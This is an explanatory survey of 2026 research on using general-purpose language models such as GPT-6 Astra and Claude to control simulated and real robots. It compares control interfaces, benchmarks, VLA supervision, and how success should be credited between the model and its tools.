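# Evaluating language models as robot controllers: benchmarks, comparisons and reasoning budgets

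## How a language model controls a robot

A large language model can control a robot through connecting software. The software sends the model camera images and sensor readings, the model replies with a command, and the robot carries it out. These are general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, that accept images as well as text and that most people use for writing, coding and answering questions. In 2026, several research groups had such models control robot arms, four-legged robots and humanoids to find out how much of their general ability carries over to physical work.

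A language model controls a robot much as a computer-use agent operates a computer. The agent looks at a screenshot, works out what to do next and replies with a mouse click or a key press, which the computer carries out. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes robot control in the same terms. The model looks at camera pictures, reasons, and outputs the next position of the robot's hand, and the robot's own controller makes the move.

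### One turn of the loop

In *From Reasoning to Action*, Espinola, Zhang and Xiang (2026) gave six models ten household tasks, such as putting a can of alphabet soup and a can of tomato sauce into a basket. The robot was a simulated Franka Panda, a single arm with a two-fingered gripper. Roboticists call the hand or gripper at the end of an arm the end effector. The simulator computed how the arm and the objects would move and drew what the cameras would see.

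Each turn starts with two small pictures, one from a fixed camera facing the scene and one from a camera on the wrist, along with twelve numbers. Three give the end effector's position in metres, six its orientation, one the last command to the gripper (open or close), and two the places where the fingers actually stopped. The finger readings help show whether a grasp worked. If the model has ordered the gripper to close and the fingers stopped well apart, they are probably holding the object; if they met, the grasp missed. Some set-ups add the angles of the arm's joints. The two-armed robot used in *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supplies twelve of these, which the model can read but cannot command.

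The model also gets the instruction, a fixed description of the robot and its coordinate axes, and a text record of the attempt so far. The record no longer includes pictures older than the previous turn.

The model then replies with a single command. In this set-up it is usually "move to", with target values for position, orientation and gripper. Any value the model leaves out stays the same. If the gripper is holding a can over the basket, the model might specify only a lower height, and on the next turn only an open gripper. The model must also include a sentence or two on what it sees and why it chose the motion.

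Software then draws a straight line from the arm's current pose to the target and divides it into small steps, about eleven per command on average. A conventional controller, with no learned components, drives the joints through these steps at twenty per second. The model then receives two new pictures and twelve new numbers, and the next turn begins.

The new pictures matter because the arm often falls short of the target. Espinola and colleagues found that the arm covered, on average, only about 64 to 72 percent of the distance the models had ordered. A model that assumes its last command was fully carried out will soon close the gripper before it reaches the object.

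An episode is one attempt at one task from one starting arrangement. Here an episode ended when both cans were in the basket, when the model stopped, or when it hit a limit, normally 80 replies or 900 small steps. The success rate is the share of episodes in which the robot completes the whole task. The simulator checks for success using its exact record of where every object is. Such information, which a real robot would have to sense, is called privileged state, and the model never received it. So a model can be wrong about having finished. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 put the tomato sauce and a bottle of ketchup in the basket, left the soup on the table and declared the task done.

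### The parts and their names

A robot's policy is whatever maps its observations to its next action. In the soup example, the language model is the policy, but a policy could also be another trained neural network or an ordinary program.

The harness is the software around the model that feeds it observations, turns its replies into robot commands and enforces limits. Tang and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for extra components such as object detectors and ready-made skills. They therefore describe their own system as running without a harness, although software still converts the model's output into joint angles.

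A robot's degrees of freedom are the independent ways in which it can move, and each joint usually adds one. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) used a Panda arm with 7, a Unitree Go2 quadruped with 12 and a Unitree G1 humanoid with 29. The control interface, or the kind of command the model may issue, determines how much of this movement the model has to manage. If the model states where the hand should go, a geometric calculation called inverse kinematics can find joint angles that put it there. If the model must set the torque of every motor in the humanoid, it has to coordinate 29 joints while keeping the robot from falling over. The model can also give instructions to a pretrained policy, which is a controller trained beforehand, such as a walking gait that accepts "forward" and "turn". Direct control means that the model chooses each numerical motion command,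 with no trained robot policy in between. The soup example counts as direct control because only geometry and conventional engineering are used to carry out the model's commands.

The last term is the reasoning budget, which is how much a model reasons before it answers. The tester can set it for current models, either as a limit in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) or as an effort level such as low, medium or high. A simulator can be paused while the model reasons, unlike a real robot, which gravity keeps acting on. Berman and colleagues paused the simulator between replies in their direct-control tests because many attempts would otherwise have failed from slow reactions. For that reason, they present the results as an approximate upper bound.

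### From choosing skills to choosing motions

The first well-known systems gave the language model a much smaller job. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) introduced SayCan, a system for a mobile robot in a kitchen. The model only picked the next skill from a fixed list, with entries such as "find a sponge" or "pick up the can". SayCan was meant to address the problem that a language model has a lot of general information about kitchens but none about the one the robot is in. Told of a spilled drink, the model may suggest a vacuum cleaner when the room doesn't have one.

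SayCan therefore scored every skill twice. The language model estimated how likely the skill was to be a sensible next step for the instruction. A value function, which is a network trained to predict success, estimated how likely the skill was to work from the robot's present state. The system multiplied the two:

chance that the skill advances the task ∝ (chance that it is the right next step) × (chance that it succeeds from here)

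The robot executed the skill with the highest product, added it to the record, and repeated the procedure until "done" had the highest product. With no apple in view, "pick up the apple" may suit the request well, but the value function lowers its score, so "find an apple" can rank first. On 101 real-world tasks, this grounding nearly doubled performance compared with versions that lacked it. Separately trained policies, not the language model, controlled the robot's movements, and the robot could perform only the listed skills.

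Having the model write programs somewhat reduced the reliance on a fixed list of skills. In *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a code-writing model turned each instruction into a short Python program that called functions for seeing and moving. For the paper's example, "move the coke can a bit to the right", a planner like SayCan would need a ready-made skill for moving things a bit to the right. The program instead moves the gripper towards the can until the can is in it, closes the gripper, reads the gripper's position, adds a tenth of a metre to one coordinate, moves there and lets go. The model chose a tenth of a metre based on its general knowledge of what "a bit" means. The object detector and the basic motions still came from other people's software. Once the program was running, it was the robot's policy, and the model was no longer involved.

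In 2023 researchers gave language models more direct control of robots' movements in two ways. One was to train the models further on robot data. For *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) took models that Google had trained on web images and text and trained them further on demonstrations recorded by 13 robots over 17 months in an office kitchen. They wrote each robot movement as a short string of whole numbers, so the model could output movements the same way it output sentences. They called this kind of model a vision-language-action model (VLA), because it takes camera images and an instruction as input and outputs robot movements. RT-2 could apply knowledge from the web to objects it had never handled, but its physical skills were limited to those in the demonstrations.

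The other way was to prompt the model without modifying it. Researchers often assumed that language models could not do low-level control, but Kwon, Di Palo and Johns (2023), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Trajectory Generators*, thought nobody had properly tested this. They prompted GPT-4 without worked examples ("zero-shot") for the full path of the gripper in 30 everyday tasks, such as wiping a plate with a sponge. It had some success on most of them. However, a separate detector supplied the objects' positions, and the robot followed each path to the end without the model looking at the scene again.

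By 2026, the model received images directly from the cameras after every move. Zhang and colleagues call this arrangement "LLM as policy" and set two conditions for it. No learned policy may sit between the language model and the robot, and the model must not have been fine-tuned for robots or for the tasks in the evaluation. Inverse kinematics is allowed because it is only geometry. They classify a model fine-tuned to turn robot observations into actions as a VLA. This distinction is already getting hard to maintain. In November 2026, Tang and colleagues reported training an open-weight reasoning model (one whose parameters anyone can download) by trial and error on simulated robot tasks. It still reasons in words before each move, as a general-purpose model does, but its skill at moving comes largely from robot training, so its score doesn't measure the same thing as the score of a model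 without that training.

### Objections to full control

In *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay of September 7, 2026, the MIT computer scientist Phillip Isola lists three reasons researchers used to give for not handing the whole job of controlling a robot to a language model: latency, poor spatial intelligence, and weak causal and physical understanding.

Latency is the delay between question and answer. *Reducing Latency in LLM-Based Natural Language Commands Processing for Robot Navigation* (Pollini, Guterres and colleagues, 2025), which Isola cites on latency, attributes the problem to the size of the models. Its method cut communication delay for a simulated mobile robot by about 7 percent. This helps, but it is nowhere near enough for a machine that needs dozens of corrections a second to stay upright.

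Fei-Fei Li, who created the ImageNet picture dataset, is a prominent advocate of the spatial objection. In *From Words to Worlds* (drfeifei, November 2025), she said that the best models of the time rarely beat chance at estimating distance, orientation and size. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, went further in an April 2026 lecture, calling current systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He argued that a good way to choose an action is to predict what each possible action would lead to, and that almost none of today's AI agents can do this. He wants systems with a world model, a component that takes the present state and an imagined action and predicts the next state. Li and LeCun both run companies that build world models, so they are not neutral about language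 models, though they may still be right.

Isola replies that these limitations are "starting to melt away" with models like Claude Fable and GPT-6 Astra. Isola thinks such models could soon be quite competent at using robots in general, and finds recent demonstrations tantalizing, but is most interested in how the ability would spread. Robot intelligence today mostly runs on the robot, and engineers slowly adapt it to each type of machine. A language model runs in the cloud and is not tuned to any one body. Any robot, car or factory arm with an internet connection could therefore gain a capable controller through a software update that gives the model access to its sensors and motors. Isola adds that the same access could let in hackers.

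Isola concedes substantial weaknesses. Models are slow between commands, because of both their thinking time and network delays. They may also be less reliable than established robotic systems, which matters most where safety is at stake, and the robots they control still perform far worse than dedicated solutions. Isola suspects that the delays and unreliability can be overcome, but gives no argument for this beyond the trend.

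There is decent evidence for the essay's case on spatial sense. Berman and colleagues replaced the camera images with written descriptions of the scene. Older Claude models did better with the text, so they had been getting little out of the images, while Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse with it. Three days after the essay, Zhang and colleagues took the snapshot of a public leaderboard on which GPT-6 Astra would outrank all 40 trained robot policies, although it failed more than three quarters of its episodes.

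Language models still take time to respond, but some setups prevent that latency from affecting the robot. An arm on a table can stand still until the model responds, and pausing a simulator removes the problem entirely. Latency still matters for a physical humanoid that is falling, because it cannot stop and wait.

Physical understanding is the least clear of the three. Zhang and colleagues watched Astra knock over a tower while reaching for the next block, and miss an object on a moving conveyor. They also took eight pick-up scenes that Astra could normally solve and reversed the coordinate axes without telling it. Astra still solved four, and in one of those episodes it wrote that it had been confusing forward and back. This is impressive, but Astra was correcting mistakes it had already made, and LeCun's complaint was about prediction. Making small moves and checking a new picture after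 each one lets a model succeed without predicting very well, as long as it can undo its mistakes, which it usually can't after toppling a tower.

### What a score belongs to

Berman and colleagues conclude that a language model's score depends as much on the robot's body and the control interface as on the model. Asking how good language models are at controlling robots is therefore badly formed unless the question specifies the robot and the interface. In one of their tests, Claude Mythos Preview controlled the same arm on the same ten tasks with and without a cursor that it could place on the camera image to read the distance at that point. Its success rate was 6 percent without the cursor and 32 percent with it.

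The choice of model also matters. Zhang and colleagues ran two other language models through the same interface as Astra, and they succeeded in fewer than 2% of episodes. Results also depend on the task. In tests by Espinola and colleagues, the models put groceries in a basket more than half the time but never put two mugs on the correct two plates. In the same tests, Claude Opus 5.5's success rate more than tripled between low and high effort. A score therefore depends on the model, control interface, robot, task and reasoning budget, and attributing a difference to one of them requires holding the other four constant.

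## Choosing what the model may command

A tester first has to decide which commands the model may issue. The widest comparison of these choices is Embody, a benchmark suite that Berman and colleagues published in July 2026. They ran twelve models on simulated robot arms and legged robots, and on simpler control problems such as balancing a pendulum. Most results come from 35 episodes per model and setting, and the main arm results from 200. All twelve models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so Embody is better evidence about the choice of commands than about what the best models can do now.

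### Motor torques

At the lowest level, the model outputs a torque for every motor at every step. The model gets no help from other software, except that the simulator waits for each reply. Success would show that the model can work out how a jointed body responds to gravity and contact, and can keep correcting its movement.

Berman and colleagues asked the models to get two robots, the G1 humanoid and the four-legged Go2, up from a collapsed pose and to keep them balanced once upright, but there were few successes to interpret. No model got the G1 to stand up, whether it commanded the motors itself or wrote a program to do so. Claude Opus 4.6 could keep a standing Go2 balanced under direct control but could not get it to its feet.

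A model can fail at this level even if it understands the physics. Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 lagged far behind the best Claude models when they commanded the Go2's motors themselves, yet the balancing programs they wrote were about as good. They apparently knew enough about balance to write a rule for it, but couldn't apply that knowledge when they had to choose each set of motor commands.

### Joint angles and hand positions

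An arm bolted to a table doesn't have to balance, and the model usually gives it only a target for the end effector. Inverse kinematics and a conventional controller then compute the joint angles and move the arm. A success shows that the model found the object in the images, judged where it was and brought the end effector to it at a workable angle, but not that the model can coordinate joints.

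Berman and colleagues tested this with a Panda arm on 40 kitchen tasks adapted from LIBERO, a widely used simulation benchmark. Success rates ran from 0 to 5.5 percent. Newer models generally got further before failing, but partial progress did not reliably predict success. Mythos Preview had the highest success rate, even though it touched and grasped objects less often than the runner-up, Opus 4.6, which made more mistakes and adjustments.

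Astra has since done much better with commands of this kind. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026), it controlled a two-armed mobile robot in 26 simulated tasks and succeeded in 46.7 percent of 510 episodes. The tasks differ from Embody's, and Astra had one annotated demonstration of each, so comparing the two figures doesn't measure progress between models. Astra succeeded in 61 percent of episodes on low-precision tasks and 11 percent on high-precision ones. When it failed to put a peg in a hole or tighten a nut, it had always brought the part to the right place first.

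Testers can also ask for joint angles, which ought to be harder. In *Embo-Harness*, Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of command with Astra on 20 tabletop tasks from the RoboLab benchmark, running each task three times. Astra succeeded in 43 to 45 percent of episodes with end-effector commands and 43 to 48 percent with joint commands, a gap of at most three episodes in 60. But it produced the joint angles directly in only about 30 percent of cases, typically for simple or repeated movements, and often wrote code to do the inverse kinematics instead. When Wu and colleagues ruled out inverse kinematics, success fell to between 17 and 20 percent.

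The label "joint control" doesn't show what a model did, because a model that can run code can rebuild the layer the tester removed. The tester therefore has to report which calculations the model could use, as well as the format of its commands. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller comparison that calls for the same caution. In its harness, Agent2Act, Astra completed eight of ten tasks with joint commands and nine with end-effector commands, but it could use the hand's calculated position to plan the joint commands.

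The interface also sets how long each command runs, which in Embo-Harness is a fixed number of control steps. Astra succeeded in 58 percent of episodes with eight steps per command and in 22 percent with thirty. The movements it commanded covered about the same distance whatever the number of steps, so the longer setting made the arm slow and could use up the episode's step limit. Success also fell from 58 to 40 percent when Astra had to specify all eight intermediate positions instead of giving only the target and letting software fill in the path.

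Wu and colleagues conclude that Astra's skill lies more in judging where things are than in generating movements. That judgment is still rough. At the highest reasoning effort and image resolution tested, Astra's estimates of the position of the object it had to handle were off by 9 centimetres on average. Its first grasp often missed, and many of its successes came from looking again and correcting.

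### Writing a controller or training one

The model can write a program that reads the sensors and controls the robot at full speed, instead of issuing commands itself. Success then shows that the model can design a controller, often by trial and error, but not that it can watch a scene and react to it. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview wrote programs that kept the Go2 balanced for nearly two seconds, which Berman and colleagues considered long enough to demonstrate stable balance. However, the robot was reset for each attempt, and only a few models ever balanced it robustly on the first attempt. When some of the starting positions had the robot on its back, Opus 4.6 never got it to stand.

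For arms, much depends on the functions the program can call. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with twelve models, the newest from late 2025, on seven tasks such as stacking cubes and inserting a peg. At the easiest level, the program could call functions that people had written for whole stages of the task, and the simulator supplied exact object positions. At the second level, the program had to find the objects with cameras. The third level replaced the ready-made functions with basic ones, such as an inverse-kinematics solver and a tool that outlines a named object in an image. The fourth removed the examples of how to use them. Average success fell at each step.

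Seven of the paper's authors also wrote programs for the same tasks, and these succeeded 88.5 percent of the time. No model matched that figure in a single attempt with the basic functions, but the comparison favored the people, who could debug their programs until they worked. Models did a good deal better when they got feedback too. Given several turns and written descriptions of changes in the scene, Gemini 3 Pro did better with the basic functions than it had in one attempt with the ready-made ones. A fuller system, which also pooled candidate programs and reused helper functions from earlier successes, matched or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks.

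Fu and colleagues recommend judging models mainly by how they perform with the basic functions, because the ready-made ones contain other people's solutions. Zhang and colleagues withheld "pick" and "place" functions from Astra for the same reason. This is right for a test of the model, but someone choosing software for a warehouse would want the test to include the ready-made functions.

A model controls the robot less directly when it trains a controller by reinforcement learning. The model writes the reward, designs the neural network and sets the training schedule, and a standard algorithm then learns the movements through repeated trials. Success therefore shows skill at machine-learning engineering. In Embody, the models had four hours and a GPU to train policies for the legged robots. GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview trained the best policies, but no model's policy got the humanoid to stand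 up.

On the simpler problems, nearly every model did worse when it trained a policy than when it wrote a program. But on TwinFlipper, a pinball-like game that Berman and colleagues invented so that no model could have seen it before, GPT-5.4 was the only model that consistently trained a competent policy, though it was relatively weak under the other interfaces. So a ranking of models under one interface may not hold under another.

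### Steering a pretrained gait

With a pretrained gait, the model sends only a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate. The gait handles balance and footfalls, leaving the model to navigate. Success therefore shows that the model can recognise places and keep track of where the robot is.

Embody's eleven tasks of this kind include walking to a table marked with a blue X, searching for a red sphere behind obstacles, and returning to the start after all the markers have vanished. Models completed the simple ones but consistently failed those that required keeping track of position for long or planning fully in advance. In one task, they saw a map of an L-shaped hallway and had to write every command before the robot moved. Practice runs helped with that task, but on a longer course neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 succeeded once, even after twenty practice runs.

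A pretrained controller doesn't always make the model's job easy. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the Galbot Team (2026) had Astra direct a simulated G1 through a trained controller that could follow a described body motion. Astra had to supply the description, which took 1,625 mutually consistent numbers for every half second. It never reached the goal in five attempts at an obstacle course, although it carried notes from each attempt to the next. A trained motion generator using the same controller got there in 13 seconds. In the team's navigation tests, Astra only had to choose quarter-metre steps and 30-degree turns, and it reached the goal in 46 of 50 episodes of following written directions. The tasks differ, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests that Astra had more trouble describing a walk than deciding where to go.

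### Supervising a VLA

When a language model supervises a VLA, the VLA proposes each movement and the language model accepts, changes or replaces it. Either one may be responsible for a success, so a success shows very little about the language model until the tester has also run the VLA alone.

Berman and colleagues paired each model with MolmoAct, a VLA, on the 40 LIBERO tasks. Every model, including the older ones, succeeded far more often than under direct control, but did substantially worse than MolmoAct on its own. Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it too often overrode proposals that would have worked.

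To see how far the models relied on MolmoAct, Berman and colleagues counted how often each one forwarded a MolmoAct proposal with all seven numbers unchanged. This follow rate was generally higher for Claude models than for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, and it was highest for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. A high follow rate could mean either good judgment or deference, so they created three new tasks in familiar LIBERO scenes. They ran 36 episodes per model on these tasks, none of which MolmoAct could complete.

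Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.4 still followed the VLA fairly closely, although its proposals now needed correcting. Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 followed it much less, so they had detected that something was wrong, but they weren't able to fix it. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 did better than MolmoAct alone, but MolmoAct never succeeded on these tasks, so a single success was enough to beat it. Only Mythos Preview solved a significant portion of the new tasks. Its tendency to override the VLA, which had reduced its success on the familiar tasks, may have helped here.

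More recent tests pair Astra with stronger or different policies. Most used π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. One used InternW0-Δ, a world action model, meaning a trained policy that also models how the scene will change. Two of the tests also ran each component separately.

| Test | Astra alone | Trained policy alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, EBench, with π0.5 | 46.7% | 41.4% | 53.0% |
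| Yao and colleagues, EBench, with InternW0-Δ | 46.7% | 49.2% | 56.0% |
| Galbot Team, ten RoboDojo tasks, with π0.5 | 26% | 15.7% | 48% |
| Galbot Team, ten RoboLab tasks, with π0.5 | 98% | 36% | 92% |
| Galbot Team, 15 RoboCasa tasks, with π0.5 | 33.3% | 22.7% | 38.7% |

The pair usually does better than either component alone, which never happened on Embody's familiar tasks. This may be partly because Astra is a newer model, but MolmoAct also left less room for improvement on tasks it already handled well. The RoboDojo gain is probably due in part to the choice of tasks, since the Galbot Team deliberately chose mostly tasks that π0.5 does badly on. The RoboDojo figure for π0.5 alone comes from published results, adjusted to the same mix of tasks. On RoboCasa, a set of mobile kitchen tasks, the pair succeeded in four more episodes out of 75 than Astra alone, which could easily be chance.

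The VLA also has to suit the tasks. The version used in RoboDojo had been trained on that benchmark's tasks. The RoboLab version had not, and its proposals slightly hindered a model that needed little help. RoboCasa results show the same split. On combinations of steps that the VLA had never trained on, Astra succeeded in 56 percent of episodes alone and 36 percent with the VLA.

How the language model and the VLA share control matters at least as much. In Embo-Harness, Astra succeeded in 90 percent of 60 episodes without a VLA. When it could hand over control at any time, it handed over most of the work, even when the VLA's predictions were unreliable, and success fell to 58 percent. When the VLA made a proposal at every step and Astra refined it, success was 97 percent. Yao and colleagues also found that Astra called on the trained policy for most steps, even in tasks where that policy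 rarely succeeded. Astra also often let go of objects when it took back control. Mythos Preview relied on its VLA too little and Astra relied on its own too much, so neither accurately judged what its VLA could do.

### What the model is told

The information a model receives can affect its score as much as the commands it may issue. The cursor that raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6 to 32 percent (from 3 to 16 of 50 episodes) identifies the object at the chosen point and gives its distance. A real robot would need a depth sensor and an object recogniser to provide the same information.

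Berman and colleagues also tried depth maps and labelled outlines of the objects, which contain much the same information in picture form, but these made little difference. The results for the walking robot were similar. A compass, which gives the robot's heading in degrees, helped every model they tested. A coloured depth overlay did almost nothing and slightly hurt the stronger models. A camera behind the robot helped Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, but not older models. Giving a model the one number it needs seems more useful than giving it a picture from which it could work the number out.

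Better images can still help a newer model a great deal. Wu and colleagues raised Astra's success rate from 65 to 83 percent by increasing the image size from 224 by 126 pixels to 640 by 360. Removing the wrist camera at the smaller size cut the rate from 65 to 30 percent. The late-2025 models in CaP-X, by contrast, did worse when they received raw camera images between attempts than with only the program's text output. If a tester uses small images to save money, the results may reflect the images more than the model's ability.

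The most generous information a model can be given is privileged state, such as the exact positions of objects. In *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents*, Tsui, Fang and Hwu (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 these positions on LIBERO and let it write, run and revise scripts. Their system, FAEA, solved 84.9 percent of 120 tasks. In Embody, no model, including Opus 4.5, scored above 5.5 percent on LIBERO tasks under direct control.

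The exact positions are not the only possible reason for that difference. FAEA also wrote code, could start again after a failure, and learned from the simulator whether each attempt had worked. Its 84.9 percent is the share of tasks for which it eventually found a working script, not the share of episodes that succeeded. With a cap of ten attempts per task, the figure was 70.6 percent. Tsui and colleagues then lifted the cap for the 35 tasks that had failed, and the model solved 17 of them. They compare these results with those of VLAs that work from camera images, but say the comparison isn't controlled. Even with exact positions, FAEA never managed to insert a peg on another benchmark, ManiSkill.

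Advice in the prompt helps less reliably than information about the scene. When Tsui and colleagues watched the recordings and added tips, such as keeping the gripper high while moving, FAEA solved 21 of the 35 failed LIBERO tasks instead of 17. On ManiSkill, the same tips lowered its successes from 60 to 57 out of 70. Wu and colleagues gave Astra twelve general reminders drawn from earlier failures, and its success rate fell from 65 to 60 percent. These differences are small, but they give no reason to expect general advice to help.

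Zhang and colleagues found that Astra succeeded less often when given one demonstration of each task, recorded with the objects arranged differently. On the same 340 arrangements, it succeeded in 22.9 percent of zero-shot runs, 17.9 percent with a demonstration in images and hand positions, and 12.9 percent with one in text. With the image version, 31 failures became successes and 48 successes became failures. Astra may have copied positions that were right only for the demonstrated arrangement, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

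EBench provides a counterexample on a task called Frame, where a demonstration raised Astra's successes from 1 of 20 to 13 of 20 by showing it how to divide the work between two arms. On Gear, where the hard part is the final fit, Astra succeeded 3 times in 20 with or without a demonstration. These results suggest that a demonstration helps a model that doesn't know what to do, but not one whose movements are too imprecise, though two tasks are weak evidence. On the fifteen RoboDojo tasks that Astra never solved unaided, it succeeded in only 2 of 300 episodes with demonstrations. The EBench demonstrations had also been processed more than RoboDojo's, as a separate copy of Astra had picked out the key moments and summarised the steps.

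Huang and colleagues removed parts of the Agent2Act harness one at a time, again using Astra. With the full harness, Astra completed nine of ten object-selection tasks. It completed eight without reports of how far each movement had missed its target, eight without depth readings, and seven without a description of the gripper's shape and how to make contact with it. It completed all ten when the harness carried out approximate versions of unreachable targets instead of rejecting them.

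Astra attempted each task only once per version, so a difference of one or two tasks is weak evidence. The number of decisions per task changed more, averaging 17 with the full harness, 36 without the reports of missed targets and 52 without the gripper description. In a separate test with four arrangements of a block-in-box task, removing the record of past actions cut successes from four to two. In both failures, Astra picked up the block and then kept repeating the same attempts to place it, as one would expect from a controller with no memory.

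### Credit for the result

Berman and colleagues argue that testing a model in isolation understates what it can do inside a robot system. A deployed robot would normally come with a trained controller, and a model that can't move the joints itself may still act capably through that controller. This matters particularly for safety assessments, because a developer who saw only the 5.5 percent result, or the humanoid lying on the floor, might conclude that the model posed no physical risk. The cursor result strengthens the argument, since one modest tool made the same model succeed five times as often.

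The VLA results support this claim less well than they seem to. On the familiar tasks, performance was better under VLA supervision than under direct control because of MolmoAct, and the language models made it worse than MolmoAct would have achieved alone. This matters little when evaluating the whole robot, but crediting the language models with the improvement is a serious error when comparing them.

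The share of movements each model supplies doesn't show how much it contributes to success either. In the Galbot Team's RoboDojo runs, the VLA π0.5 supplied 85.6 percent of the steps, but on its own it succeeds only about 16 percent of the time on those tasks, compared with 48 percent when paired with Astra. A few corrections can determine whether an episode succeeds. In one disk-stacking trial, the VLA was about to release a disk that was still above its support. Astra stopped the release, lowered the disk until it touched the support, and then let the VLA finish.

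A better test runs the model alone, the tool alone and the two together from the same starting states. The Galbot Team did this on RoboCasa and found a loss that the average hides. Astra failed all ten episodes of two tasks, setting up a coffee mug and washing lettuce, both with and without the VLA. The VLA alone completed five of the ten. Without its solo runs, both tasks would have looked too hard for the robot.

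## Choosing the tasks, and why no benchmark is standard

After settling on the commands, the tester has to pick tasks. Most testers take them from a benchmark, a published collection of tasks with scenes, instructions and a rule for deciding success. In autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 98 percent of its episodes on two benchmarks and in none on another. Some of that difference comes from the tasks and some from how each team connected the model to the robot. Researchers built most of these benchmarks for purposes other than testing general-purpose language models as robot controllers.

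### What the benchmarks measure

The cheapest benchmarks don't involve a working robot. *RoboBench* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,092 questions about images and videos of robots. A model might have to pick the right place to grasp an object, write a plan for a long task, or explain why an attempt failed. Such a test is quick to run and measures seeing separately from planning. But no robot acts on the answers, so the model never has to deal with their consequences.

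Another problem with the planning questions is that GPT-5.4 evidently didn't need the images to answer them, since it scored 70.9 out of 100 with images and 73.7 without. People scored 54.5, lower than all twelve proprietary models, so the score doesn't measure the ability to get the task done. The perception questions are a better test, since GPT-5.4 scored 56 on them with images and 27 without. Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned several open-weight models into VLAs. The models that had done better on questions about objects also did better on CALVIN, a simulated manipulation benchmark, with a correlation of 0.88. This is some evidence that the questions are relevant to control, though it comes from a handful of models that had been trained for robot control before they were tested on CALVIN.

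Planning benchmarks include a robot, but ready-made skills carry out the physical actions. *EmbodiedBench* (2025) tests both planning and low-level manipulation. Its 24 models did well at planning, but the best at manipulation, GPT-4o, averaged only 28.9 percent. These models are old now, but the gap shows why a planning score can't substitute for a control score.

A planning benchmark can still be hard. *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction*, by Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach, tests models from early 2026 on BuilderBench, which requires a robot arm to build structures out of blocks. The model receives the exact position of every block and can call a pick-and-place command. In one task, two blocks have to rest side by side on top of a third. They slide off unless the model first turns the bottom block by 45 degrees, which gives them more to rest on. Claude Opus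 4.6 did not discover this in its three episodes. That is a failure of reasoning, but the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can find the blocks or, if it uses the pick-and-place command, grip them.

These omissions matter because locating objects precisely and gripping them are the hard parts for the best models. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang et al., 2026) analysed Astra's individual moves on twelve manipulation benchmarks. Astra had to state the aim of each move, and a second instance of Astra judged whether the move had achieved it. More than half of the failed moves were failed grasps, and only 0.2 percent failed because Astra acted on the wrong object or in the wrong order. That figure slightly understates such errors because it counts only moves that contradicted Astra's stated intention. If Astra meant to press the wrong key and pressed it, the move counted as a success. Even so,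 the figure suggests that questions and planning tasks mostly test what Astra already does well.

In manipulation suites, the model does the whole job. LIBERO, from 2023, has 130 tasks for a single arm, designed for studying how a robot transfers knowledge from earlier tasks to new ones. Meta-World+, a reworked version of a 2020 suite, has 50 short tasks, such as opening a drawer. RoboDojo, from 2026, has 42 simulated tasks in five groups, including precision, memory and long tasks.

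Researchers built all of these suites to compare trained policies. A trained policy doesn't need a written prompt, doesn't call functions and takes about the same time over every decision, so the suites set no rules for any of these. They also cover a narrow range of tasks. LIBERO and Meta-World, for example, contain no liquids or cloth. The main attraction of a general-purpose model is that it might do jobs nobody trained it for, and short tabletop tasks are a poor test of that.

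RoboWorld aims to cover a broader range of tasks. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, had Claude Opus 5.5 write 25 simulations of physical work, including welding, titration and pouring wine, which they selected using US economic data. In one task, a humanoid has to copy a coloured diagram of the Golden Gate Bridge onto a whiteboard. The simulator checks that the robot has covered at least 90 percent of each of the diagram's twelve elements and left no more than a square centimetre of ink elsewhere. The suite has 175 environments for training and 25 for testing.

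### Where the scores mislead

A benchmark can distinguish between models only if some of them succeed some of the time. Success on Meta-World+ is already at 98 percent, which leaves almost no room to measure gains from a better model, a better interface or more reasoning. Three of the four models that Huang and colleagues compared on RoboColiseum had nearly perfect scores for following instructions. Other results are near zero. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9 percent of its RoboDojo episodes, and the small GPT-6 Luna failed all 300 episodes when Espinola and colleagues ran it on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long LIBERO tasks.

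All three models evaluated on RoboWorld's test tasks scored zero. They weren't close, as the best average partial credit was 0.06 out of 1. Aggarwal and Welleck wanted tasks that current models couldn't solve, so this result is partly by design. They required evidence that every interaction in a task was physically possible, but not that anyone had completed the whole task. In the whiteboard demonstrations, for example, an artificial force pulled the cap off the marker and pressed the tip against the board. Most of the tasks are probably feasible for some controller, but a zero here is weaker evidence about the model than a zero on a task that something has completed.

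A model may also do well on a task because its training text described it. Exercises such as balancing an inverted pendulum are common in that text. Berman and colleagues kept two of these exercises for comparison and invented a new one, TwinFlipper. The model controls a set of pinball flippers and earns points for the time the ball spends above a certain height without touching anything. Careful, controlled bounces earn much more than the obvious approach of slamming the ball upwards.

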